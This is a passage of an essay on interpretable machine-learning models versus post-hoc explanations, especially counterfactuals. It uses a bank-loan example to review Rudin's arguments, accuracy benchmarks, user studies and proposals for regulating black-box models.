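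Rudin argues that if many different models are nearly as good as the best one, at least one of them is probably simple. In the simplest version of the theory, the simple models are a random sample of all models. If 1% of all models are good and 500 models are simple, the chance that at least one simple model is good is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. If only one model in a million is good, the chance falls to 0.05%. The argument therefore seems to depend on the share of good models, called the Rashomon ratio, being large.

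But the measured ratios are tiny. Semenova and colleagues estimated them for 38 public datasets, using decision trees with seven levels and a tolerance of five percentage points. The ratios they call large are around 10⁻³⁹, so even a trillion randomly chosen trees would almost certainly include no good one. The argument therefore holds only if the simple models are much more likely to include a good one than a random sample is, and they acknowledge that random sampling is artificial. Their more realistic theorem requires that every good model has a simple model close to it, and that small changes in a model cause only small changes in its loss. Under these conditions a large Rashomon set contains many simple models, but the first condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. They also acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

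The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. On the datasets with the largest ratios, five algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, came within about five percentage points of one another. Semenova and colleagues found no dataset with a large ratio on which the algorithms performed very differently, though the algorithms sometimes performed alike when the ratio was small too. This suggests an easy test for the bank. It can run several standard algorithms, and if they perform about equally well, it has good reason to spend time looking for a readable model. But five points is a generous definition of "about equally well", since it would mean 500 more mistakes on 10,000 loan applications.

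Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why so many good models exist. By noise they mean randomness in the outcome. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on illnesses and redundancies that no application form can record. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors vary more from one sample to another.
2. A model fitted to one sample therefore does worse on the next.
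3. Analysts notice this when they test on held-out data, and switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good, so an even simpler good one may exist.

They proved the first step for several kinds of noise. They tested the third step by adding noise to four real datasets, and found that the best depth for a decision tree fell. They tested the fourth by calculating Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets, and found that the ratio fell as the models became more complex. They say the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

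The argument makes it plausible that a bank gains little from a very complicated model. But "simpler" in these steps means a smaller class of models, which people may still be unable to read. The researchers saw the same effect in boosted trees, where fewer trees worked best when there was more noise. An ensemble cut from 500 trees to 100 is simpler but still a black box. The argument also gives no reason to expect a good readable model where there is little noise and the pattern is intricate, as in recognising objects in photographs.

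### How large is the gap on tabular data?

Comparisons across many datasets give a more direct answer. In an early comparison, cited in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand found that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a test on 16 drug research tasks, in which random forests beat the main interpretable model by an average of less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. An AUC difference near 0.1 would be large, since only 0.5 separates random guessing from a perfect score. The same review describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

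Newer interpretable models are more accurate than older ones, especially at predicting quantities. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. On the 137 that involved predicting a quantity, the most accurate methods were explainable boosting machines (additive models with boosted curves) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. Plain linear models were among the least accurate. On the 79 yes-or-no tasks, explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead, but the results of most methods overlapped, including logistic regression and solver-optimised decision trees. A bank therefore loses less accuracy by using a simple model for a yes-or-no decision than for estimating an amount. The methods that search for the smallest model took much longer to train.

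Billa and colleagues included no black boxes, so their ranking can't show how much accuracy interpretable models lose. They cite a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues, which they consider strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *XNNTab* (2025) gives evidence for the trade-off. Its neural network, designed to have readable internal features, beat the older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. It matched XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on two datasets and fell slightly short on three. People who propose a new method have an incentive to tune it more carefully than its rivals. Rudin makes this complaint about black boxes, but it applies equally to new interpretable models.

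Boosted trees are also no longer the strongest competitor on small and medium-sized datasets. For years they and other tree ensembles came first in large comparisons on tables, as *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) recounts, but a tabular foundation model called TabPFN now does better at these sizes. TabPFN is a large neural network that its developers train once, on artificial data, and that can then make predictions for a new table without further training. *TabTune* (2025), which presents software for using such models, puts their typical advantage over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy, and at 1.5 to 2.5 points for the best ones when nobody adapts them to the task. It also says that boosted trees may be preferable for large, well-labelled problems. According to *OmniTabBench* (2026), TabPFN's design suits tables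 of up to 10,000 rows and 500 features, which is smaller than a big lender's records.

If the best additive models roughly match boosted trees, and foundation models beat boosted trees by about two points, then a bank with a few thousand past loans might now lose about two points of accuracy by insisting on a readable model. This is a guess from separate studies on different data, and the gap on any one dataset could be zero or much larger. But Rudin made her claim in 2018, when boosted trees were the benchmark, and its strongest form is harder to defend today. A two-point loss would mean 200 more wrong decisions on 10,000 applications. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the bank and its customers gain from being able to find errors.

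The accuracy gap may narrow again, because researchers can use foundation models to build interpretable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a foundation model called GAMformer, which estimates the curves of an additive model in a single step. Nobody can follow how the network arrives at the curves, but the predictions come only from the curves, so a reader can check them as they would those of any other additive model.

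Readable models lose the most accuracy when several features matter only in combination. For example, if the correct answer is yes when an odd number of three boxes are ticked and no otherwise, an additive model with a term for each box and each pair of boxes can't get all eight cases right. A decision tree can, but it needs eight leaves, and each additional box doubles that number. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that single trees also tend to overfit and become unwieldy when there are many features. Boosting reduces these weaknesses but makes the result harder to read.

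Average accuracy can also hide a loss that falls on a few people. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that additive models restricted to very few features can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. If only 1% of applicants are seasonal workers, a model that ignores seasonal income could misjudge all of them and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy. Chang and colleagues also found that equally accurate additive models can contradict each other. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) similarly reports that models that predict equally well can have quite different graphs. When many models predict about equally well (a large Rashomon set), it is easier to find an accurate one that people can read, but they have less assurance that the pattern it shows is real.

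### Images and text

The best neural networks far outperform any model that people can read in full at recognising images, understanding free text and doing what large language models do. A single pixel, unlike a tabular feature such as debt, means nothing by itself, so a short formula over pixels would be useless and inaccurate. Rudin accepts that neural networks have a major advantage on images, but argues that designers can make part of such a network's reasoning visible without losing accuracy.

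Rudin's main example is the prototype network, which she developed with Chen, Li and colleagues. It is an ordinary image network with an extra layer at the end. During training, this layer picks out parts of training images that are typical of each class, such as the head or feathers of a blue jay. To classify a new photograph, the network measures how similar parts of the photograph are to these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each class. For a clay-coloured sparrow, it can display the matching head, throat and feathers from training photographs. The network calculates its answer from these similarities, so the display isn't a post-hoc explanation. Rudin reports that the networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from, though harder to train.

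The similarity score itself remains opaque. A viewer can see that the network matched this throat to that one, but not whether it did so because of the colour, the shape or the lighting, since the layers that calculate the score are as unreadable as those in any other network. She would also still need a counterfactual search to find out what change to the photograph would produce a different label, whereas a loan applicant can work this out from the formula.

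A bank that wants to use applicants' letters as well as their figures would face the same limit. It could use a language model to label each applicant's job as secure or not, based on the letter, and add that label to its formula as a third feature. People could still read the formula, but they couldn't follow how the language model produced the label.

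## Which explanations help people understand and decide?

An applicant who has the bank's formula could work out far more than one who has a single counterfactual, but she may not manage it in practice. To find out, researchers give people explanations and then test them. They measure several different things:

- whether people can predict what the model will decide about a new case;
- whether they notice when the model is wrong;
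- whether they make better decisions of their own;
- whether they find the explanation satisfying and trust the model.

These measures often give conflicting results. People can like an explanation they learn nothing from, so the bank couldn't tell from a customer satisfaction survey whether its letters are useful.

### The psychological case for counterfactuals

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) traces much of the enthusiasm for counterfactuals to a review by the computer scientist Tim Miller, who wanted explanations designed around the people who use them. Psychologists have found that human explanations are typically contrastive, meaning they address why one thing happened instead of another. When an applicant asks why a bank refused her, she usually wants to know why it didn't approve her instead, and a counterfactual answers that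 question. People also spontaneously imagine how things could have gone differently, especially after a bad or unexpected outcome, and doing so seems to help them plan.

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) summarises the psychologist Ruth Byrne's theory of how people understand these two kinds of explanation. Someone who reads the causal explanation "the bank refused her because she earned £30,000" at first pictures one situation. Someone who reads the counterfactual "if she had earned £36,000, she would have got the loan" pictures two, the imagined one and the real one. Eye-tracking experiments support this, since people who hear a counterfactual look at pictures of both situations. Counterfactuals should therefore give people more information but take more effort to understand.

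Much of this evidence concerns counterfactuals that people make up themselves. When they do this, people prefer to change events that were recent, unusual or under someone's control. They may blame a crash on a drunk driver, yet imagine avoiding it by taking a different route home. A program that minimises distance does not take these preferences into account, so its counterfactuals may seem less natural. Few designers have checked whether they do. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which 21% included any test with users and about 7% tested the specific properties of the proposed method.

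### "If" or "because"

Warren and her co-authors tested 127 people with an app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol drunk, drinking time and whether their stomach was full. Participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's prediction after each one. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. Another group read that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units, and a control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without help.

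Over both rounds, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the gap between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, and it amounts to fewer than four extra correct answers in 80. The groups differed more in satisfaction and trust. Satisfaction averaged 27.8 out of 40 with counterfactuals, 25.9 with no explanation and 22.8 with causal explanations, although the causal group predicted at least as well as the control group. Trust followed the same order.

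Whichever explanation they had read, people improved from the first round to the second on gender and stomach fullness, which have two values each, but not on weight, units or time, which are quantities. Income and debt are also quantities, so loan applicants may find it just as hard to learn a bank's rule from examples.

Celar and Byrne repeated the comparison with 177 people, using the same app and a fictional one that classifies chemicals as safe or unsafe to handle. Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the apps' decisions equally well with either. They were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals, compared with 50% for random guessing.

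In a second experiment, 173 other people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactuals made slightly better decisions overall, with the type of explanation accounting for about 3% of the variation. They did better on the safe cases, but people who had read causal explanations did better on the dangerous ones. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has more effect when it mentions the bad outcome, such as that an empty stomach would have put a safe driver over the limit. The usual letter to a refused loan applicant mentions only the good outcome that she missed. If the finding carries over to loans, she might learn more from a causal explanation.

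### Which counterfactual is easiest to use?

Many researchers constrain the search to make counterfactuals more realistic, assuming this helps people. Kuhl and colleagues tested the assumption with an online game in which players fed a group of aliens. Each player chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the group grew or shrank depending on the mixture. After every two of the 12 rounds, players saw what they could have chosen for a better result. Half of them got the closest counterfactual, and the other half got one that the researchers counted as plausible because it came from the model's training data.

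The researchers expected plausible counterfactuals to work better, but players who saw the closest ones had significantly larger groups of aliens in the last two rounds. The difference in the final round was large, at 1.1 standard deviations. Both sets of players rated their explanations about equally, and neither was better at naming the plants that mattered. The researchers suggest that small changes to a player's own choice are easier to learn from. Plausibility may matter more to a loan applicant, who knows what a realistic salary looks like, than to players who can't know what a realistic alien diet looks like. The sample was also small, since the researchers excluded 26 of 100 players for careless or suspicious answers.

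Replacing a single point with a range brought a larger improvement. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed 252 people explanations of refused loans. Some got a point, such as an income of $854, and others got a range in which every application would succeed, such as any income from $412 to $1,013. Participants then answered 12 questions about which change would bring approval, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature was closest to causing a refusal.

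People shown regions got 9.2 questions right on average, compared with 5.5 for people shown points, and rated their own understanding higher, at 18.3 out of 25 compared with 13.5. The researchers wrote the answer options by changing values around each explanation, so people could often look up the answer in a region but had to guess it from a point. This makes the result less surprising, but an applicant would have the same advantage when checking whether her new salary is enough. Of the 125 people shown points, 45 said they judged a new application by how close it seemed to the counterfactual. That method would mislead them at the second bank, which approves an income of £36,000 but refuses £38,000. The result is encouraging for explanation cards, which also describe regions.

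### Comparing counterfactuals with a readable model

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, compared counterfactuals with a readable model. He asked 400 adults in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. A quarter got no explanation. Another quarter saw a scoring system, made from a logistic regression, with points for each of six features. The rest got explanations of a small neural network, either Shapley values for the features or two counterfactuals, one about the loan's amount and one about its duration. The network and the regression behaved similarly for applicants like this one and were about equally accurate overall.

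Participants answered two questions on each of three skills, so the highest possible score for each skill is 2:

| Explanation | Which features helped or hurt | What to change when reapplying | What other changes would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactuals | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.56 |
| Shapley values | 1.52 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Points system | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

The points system was the only explanation that improved all three scores significantly compared with no explanation. It also had the highest score for what to change, which is the question counterfactuals are meant to answer. Counterfactuals helped with that question, but they seemed to make people worse at predicting the effect of changes the explanations didn't mention. John-Mathews suggests that counterfactuals drew attention away from the other features.

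People also misjudged how much they had learned. Those shown counterfactuals felt more able to predict other decisions than the control group, which saw no explanation (4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9), but were worse at it. Those shown Shapley values felt more able to change the outcome but did no better at changing it than the control group.

These are preliminary results about one applicant, with only two questions per skill. The points system had an obvious advantage, since it listed every feature that the questions asked about. With 50 features, the list would be much harder to use. Some correct answers also went against common sense. Asking for €3,500 improved the applicant's chances, while asking for €1,000 didn't, which probably helps explain why the control group scored so badly on questions about what to change.

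Some questions are hard to answer even with a short, readable model. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Isaac Lage and others in which people saw a system's complete rules. Participants predicted its recommendations quickly and accurately, but when asked whether changing one input would change a recommendation, they were slower and less accurate, and found the task harder. An interpretable model contains its counterfactuals, but readers still have to work them out, so a bank that publishes its formula has good reason to include a counterfactual in its letters as well.

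Other comparisons between types of explanation have had mixed results. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, Wang and Yin found that counterfactuals and feature importances improved people's understanding of a model that predicts re-arrest by similar amounts. On a task about types of forest, the only improvement was that people given counterfactuals felt they understood more. Warren and colleagues describe a study by van der Waa and others of a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. Its explanations used either rules or examples to contrast the advice with an alternative. The rules helped people identify the feature that determined the advice, and made them feel they understood the system better. But neither rules nor examples made people better than a control group at predicting the correct dose.

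### Choosing what to do next

A refused applicant needs to understand the decision and also choose what to do about it. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos asked people to act as career counsellors for students who had been turned down for a paid internship, and to choose courses for each student to take before reapplying. The students needed money for rent, so the plan had to be quick as well as successful. The algorithm had data on the students' skills but not on when the college offered each course.

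In the first experiment, 100 people saw a counterfactual for some students, giving skill levels that would have got them the internship. For other students, they saw reason codes, which ranked the skills that mattered most. Success rates were similar, at 78.5% with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes. When the timetable made the recommended courses slow to complete, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes. A two-semester plan was always possible, but most people followed the counterfactual closely and missed it. When the timetable suited the recommendation, plans made with counterfactuals were slightly faster, at 2.00 semesters compared with 2.08.

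This supports Rudin's point that the decision-maker doesn't know which change is easiest for the applicant. Even so, 74% of participants preferred the counterfactuals, mainly because they were specific. In another experiment, people who saw two counterfactuals instead of one succeeded 88% of the time, significantly more often than with reason codes. But they still chose slower plans when neither recommendation suited the timetable. A bar chart showing how much each skill mattered was no better than the plain list, though 76% of people preferred the chart.

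The reason codes worked well partly because the task was simple. More of any skill always helped, so people needed to know only which skills mattered most. In John-Mathews's loan example, people also needed to know which direction to move in, and Shapley values didn't tell them. The internship study left out interpretable models on purpose, because the researchers assumed that institutions would not reveal their full rule. That rule was a weighted sum of four skills, so anyone who had it could have checked each possible plan against the timetable, although some people would no doubt have made arithmetic mistakes.

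### Noticing when the model is wrong

The best-known argument for readable models is that people can find their mistakes, as doctors and researchers did with the asthma rule. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. All versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any differences in the results had to come from the model's presentation.

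People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw all eight weights were worst, behind even those who saw none. Seeing the two-feature model didn't make people follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, even though they would have done better by copying its estimates than by adjusting them.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. A repeat of the experiment with lower prices and 750 new participants gave the same result.

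They think the weights distracted people from the unusual apartment. In a later experiment, a warning about the odd combination of rooms largely removed the difference between visible and hidden models. The difference also disappeared when people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. A bank could flag unusual applications for its loan officers and ask for their opinion before showing them the score.

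The experiment doesn't contradict the asthma case. The researchers designed the apartment by reading the model's weights and looking for a case the model would get wrong. Reading the model therefore helped experts who were looking for a flaw, but hindered members of the public who were estimating a series of prices. The study didn't test counterfactuals or other post-hoc explanations, so it can't show whether those would have been better or worse for spotting errors.

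In the insulin study, people tended to follow wrong advice with or without an explanation. Celar and Byrne got a different result when they reversed all their apps' decisions and explanations. In the alcohol version, people's own decisions matched the app's wrong ones only 43% of the time, because they relied on what they already knew. In the chemical version, the figure was 53%, close to guessing. "If" and "because" explanations made no significant difference in either version. Unlike participants in the insulin study, these participants didn't see the app's answer when they decided, so they had no advice to copy. Celar and Byrne mention finance as an area where people may have few prior beliefs. If so, a refused applicant would find it hard to notice that an explanation makes no sense, whatever its form.

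### Counterfactuals rewritten by language models

Most software returns a counterfactual as a row of values, and researchers have begun to use language models to turn these rows into prose. Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, give a small language model a person's data, the counterfactual and some instructions, and the model writes three drafts. Another model combines the drafts into a final text. The researchers trained both models on examples written by a larger model so that the system would need little computing power to run.

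To check the facts, they also make the language model fill in a form with each feature's value before and after the change. A program then compares these values with the real ones. They count both the share of features that are right and the share of texts in which every feature is right. The two shares can differ a lot. If each of ten features is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are right in only about 82% of the texts.

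The prose can be wrong even when the form is correct. Suppose a language model tells the refused applicant, "Once you earn £36,000, your finances will be strong enough for this loan." The income is right, but the sentence leaves out the condition that her debt must stay the same, and turns a statement about the current model into a promise. It also gives the strength of her finances as the reason, which the language model must have guessed, because it received two sets of values and not the bank's formula. Giorgi and colleagues also have people rate the texts, but the five questions are about clarity and coherence. People's opinions often disagree with their test scores, so high ratings wouldn't show that readers had understood the decision.

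Explaining counterfactuals in prose may not improve understanding much. VanNostrand and colleagues presented the same counterfactuals as tables, as sentences and as marks on number lines. The format had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right, but people took about eight minutes to answer with sentences, compared with six with number lines. The sentences came from a fixed template, so a language model might do better by adapting the text to the reader.

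A conversation could be more useful than a polished letter. Giorgi and colleagues mention TalkToModel, a system that lets people ask about a model's predictions in ordinary language. An applicant could ask such a system what would happen if her debt rose to £9,000 while she was working towards the higher salary. She could rely on the answer if the system ran those figures through the bank's model instead of using a prediction made up by the language model.

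## Does Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes hold for counterfactuals?

A bank could send every refused applicant a true and well-written counterfactual, and Rudin would still want it to replace the model. Her argument covers decisions that seriously affect people's lives, and troubleshooting, where someone has to find out what is wrong with a model. In outline:

1. In these situations, people need to understand how the model reaches its outputs.
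2. Explanations of a black box don't give them that understanding. They are unfaithful to the model and leave out too much. The black box also makes it hard to take outside information into account and easy to enter wrong data.
3. An interpretable model does give them that understanding.
4. An interpretable model that is about as accurate usually exists.
5. People should therefore build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes.

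The fourth premise has good support for tabular data, though less than it had in 2018. Counterfactuals mainly raise doubts about the second premise, because Rudin mostly had other kinds of explanation in mind when she argued for it. She discusses counterfactuals in an appendix, where her main objection is that the bank doesn't know which change is easiest for the applicant. She adds that they have "many of the other pitfalls", but the only one she names is the problem of outside information.

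### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong" because an explanation that agreed completely with what the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's version of the argument, in which either the explanations are always right and the model is no longer a black box, or they are sometimes wrong and nobody can trust them.

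This is a good argument against a second model that imitates the first, which is what Rudin means by an explanation. It also has mathematical support. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, no practical computation can produce explanations that are both interpretable and faithful to the model's predictions.

But a statement can be completely true without describing the whole model. "With an income of £36,000 and the same debt, you would have got the loan" is correct, but the bank couldn't use it in place of its model, because it doesn't determine the bank's decisions on other applications. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* summarises the view of critics that any match between a post-hoc explanation and the black box's reasoning is a matter of chance. A counterfactual describes only what the model would output for a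 different input, not how it reasons, and the bank can confirm that output with one query.

The same counterfactual statement can be reliable or unreliable depending on how it was produced. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine that a black-box model refuses Steve a loan. LIME fits a linear model that would also have refused him, and someone uses its coefficients to tell him that he would have got the loan if his income had been a certain percentage higher. The paper calls this a rationalisation, because a linear model can match a nonlinear one at one point but not everywhere. The statement has the form of a counterfactual, but nobody has tested the higher income on the black box.

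In one of Rudin's examples, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a tool that predicts re-arrest. That model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not use race at all. A counterfactual would have been better evidence than the linear model. If changing only a defendant's race changed the score, COMPAS would depend on race, whether or not its formula is linear. If the score stayed the same for one defendant, it might still change for another, so showing that COMPAS does not depend on race would take many checks, and outsiders may be unable to run even one on a secret model.

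*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes a related complaint, that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation rather than the model. Under its standard, a decision is contestable if the person can examine the reasoning, find a specific point of disagreement and challenge the decision on that basis. Counterfactuals meet only part of this standard. The applicant can dispute the income the bank recorded for her, and if she wins, the real decision changes, but she can't argue that the bank gives debt too much weight, because she doesn't know the weight.

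### What a true counterfactual leaves out

Rudin's objection about missing information is harder to answer. Her example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's output. For one photograph, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". A viewer could see which part of the image the network used but not how it used that part.

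Counterfactuals have the same weakness. The two banks with different rules gave the refused applicant identical counterfactuals, and Günther and colleagues proved that a valid counterfactual may reveal nothing about how a complex model treats other people. Wachter and colleagues accept part of this, describing counterfactuals as "intentionally restricted" and warning that a single one may point to correct data that the person can't change, even when changing something else would have worked. They suggest offering several, which helps the applicant but still leaves most of the model unknown.

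Missing information matters even more in troubleshooting. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that used the word "portable" in the images, which referred to the equipment and not the patient. She writes that the problem would have been noticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". She thus concedes that explanations can sometimes expose a serious fault.

A counterfactual could have exposed the classifier's reliance on the word, since someone could erase the word and see whether the diagnosis changes. But she would first have to suspect the word, or a search would have to find that change among all the others, and unrestricted searches on images tend to return changes too small to see. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to find systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

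### Information the model doesn't have

Judges and loan officers often know things that aren't in the database. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to combine it with the score somehow. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out. They would see the omission if they could read the model.

Suppose the refused loan applicant has £5,000 in savings, which the bank's formula ignores. A loan officer who has the formula sees that it leaves out savings and that the applicant is 0.3 short. Using £3,000 of the savings to pay off debt would close the gap, so the officer has a good reason to approve the loan.

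An officer who has only the counterfactual, a debt of £5,000, can do the same calculation. It gives her a useful measure of how far the applicant is from approval. But she can't tell whether the model already takes the applicant's savings into account. If it does, using them to pay down the debt would lower the score because the savings would be gone, and the officer would be counting the same money twice.

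The bank could prevent this mistake by publishing a list of the features its model uses, without the formula. A judge with such a list for COMPAS would see that it omits the seriousness of the crime, so she would know to weigh that herself. She would have less idea how heavily to weigh it, because she wouldn't know how the model weights the other factors.

### Mistakes in the data

A COMPAS form has more than 130 entries, so it is likely to contain at least one mistake, and Rudin reports that such mistakes have sometimes decided whether a person got bail. A counterfactual doesn't shorten the form, but it can help someone find an error. Wachter and colleagues call this a guided audit. A person who wants to correct her records may face tens of thousands of items without knowing which affected the decision, and a counterfactual gives her a place to start.

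They add that the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes, suits this purpose. It corresponds to a simple model of errors in which mistakes in different entries are independent and the probability of an error of size e is proportional to exp(−|e|/b), where b is the typical size of errors in that entry. To get the probability of several errors together, one multiplies these terms:

exp(−|e₁|/b₁) × exp(−|e₂|/b₂) × … = exp(−(|e₁|/b₁ + |e₂|/b₂ + …))

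The sum in the last bracket is the scaled L1 distance. So if each difference is scaled by the typical size of errors, the nearest counterfactual is also the most probable set of mistakes that could have caused the refusal. If errors at the bank are proportional to the usual spreads, a debt recorded £3,000 too high is a more likely cause than an income recorded £6,000 too low.

The most likely mistake may not be the actual one, though. Suppose the applicant earns £37,000 but the bank has recorded £30,000. With the right figure she would score 0.05 and get the loan. Her letter mentions only her debt. She checks that figure, finds it correct, and may well stop looking. A second counterfactual that changed her income would have led her to the error, as would a copy of the two figures the bank used. If the form had 130 entries, a letter that named two of them would cover less than 2% of it, although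 those two entries can change the decision.

Rudin also objects that troubleshooting an explained black box means troubleshooting two models instead of one. This applies to LIME, whose linear model may itself be wrong. A counterfactual search adds a program that can fail, but not a second model. Its usual failure is to return an answer that doesn't change the decision, which can be detected by running that answer through the classifier.

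For counterfactuals, Rudin can give up the claim that explanations must be wrong and keep her conclusion. The formula tells the applicant more than the counterfactual does, because she can work out the counterfactual from it but not the reverse. If a readable model is just as accurate, the applicant loses nothing by receiving it, and the bank can still put a counterfactual in her letter. Anyone who prefers the black box needs another reason, such as better accuracy, a lower cost or the owner's wish for secrecy.

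### Who profits from a black box?

Rudin considers the company's financial interest in its model the main obstacle to interpretable models, and sees no way around it except policy. A company can charge for every prediction of a secret model, but nobody needs to pay for predictions they can make themselves from a list of three rules. A secret model that is too simple could also be reverse engineered, which gives the company a reason to make it complicated.

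The company may not suffer from its model's mistakes, either. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed predictions from a company called BreezoMeter that rated the air ideal for outdoor activities, when other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. A prisoner can spend years in jail because of a wrong entry in a risk score, while the company that designed the score suffers no harm. Counterfactuals leave these incentives in place. They may even strengthen them, because they let a company offer an explanation and keep its model secret.

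Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. Rudin answers that a model people can game was probably badly designed, since whatever improves a credit score should also make someone a better borrower. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives an example where this fails. American borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. FICO and Experian even recommend guides to improving one's rating. A counterfactual that recommends a lower debt ratio would encourage the same trick, so a bank that worries about gaming has a reason to withhold counterfactuals as well as its formula.

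Rudin makes two proposals:

- **A ban:** for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may use a black box when an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. Selling one anyway could count as a form of false advertising.
- **A duty to report:** anyone who introduces a black box must also publish how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

To replace the lost licence fees, Rudin suggests paying the developer of an interpretable model a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She admits that the ban could discourage companies from doing useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly.

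The ban would be difficult to enforce. Suppose a bank's neural network correctly classifies 84% of past loans and its best interpretable scoring system 82%. A regulator would have to decide whether the two perform equally well. On a test of 1,000 loans, chance alone typically moves each figure by about one percentage point, so the true gap could be close to zero or nearer to four points. The bank could also claim that no interpretable model was good enough, even if it had hardly looked for one.

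The duty to report avoids the first difficulty, because applicants and regulators could see both figures and judge the gap. It doesn't remove the second, because a bank that wants to keep its network has little reason to work hard on the alternative. Rudin hopes the risk of public criticism would make companies careful, but critics would need the data to show that a better interpretable model exists. In November 2026 Kayser-Bril still presented the ban as an option for legislators, and he gave the same commercial reason why companies don't choose interpretable models on their own.

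### What counts as interpretable?

A law that favours interpretable models also needs a test for them. Lipton argues that the word has no agreed meaning and separates three things people mean by it:

- **Simulatability:** a person can work through every step from input to prediction in reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it reaches a unique solution.

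The loan formula passes all three tests, but many linear models don't. A linear model with thousands of features fails the first test, and a compact neural network may be easier to work through. Linear models often need heavily processed features to match the accuracy of neural networks, and those features make them fail the second test. Even when the features are familiar, the weights can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

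*Against Interpretability* (2020) goes further and disputes that there is an important black box problem at all, partly because words like "interpretable" lack precise meanings for algorithms. That seems too quick, because although Rudin agrees that no definition fits every field, a regulator could still write one for loans. It could, for example, limit the number of features and require that a trained loan officer be able to calculate any score by hand.

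Without such a definition, people will apply "interpretable" more loosely to new methods. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) presents a system that gives each feature's contribution to a prediction without a separate explainer. The contributions come from a linear score made for that one case, and they don't show how the system chose the coefficients. An applicant could check the sum, but if her income rose, the coefficients might change too, so she couldn't work out her own counterfactual from the formula.

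Lipton advises those who use post-hoc methods to state a clear objective and show that the explanation achieves it. Counterfactuals do this well if the objective is to identify a change that reverses the decision, but badly if it is to show how the model works. He also warns that people may tune explanations to be plausible. American universities have attributed admissions decisions to qualities like "leadership" when the real reason was racial or gender discrimination. Similarly, a bank with many true counterfactuals to choose from could always send the least embarrassing one.

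### Is tested accuracy enough?

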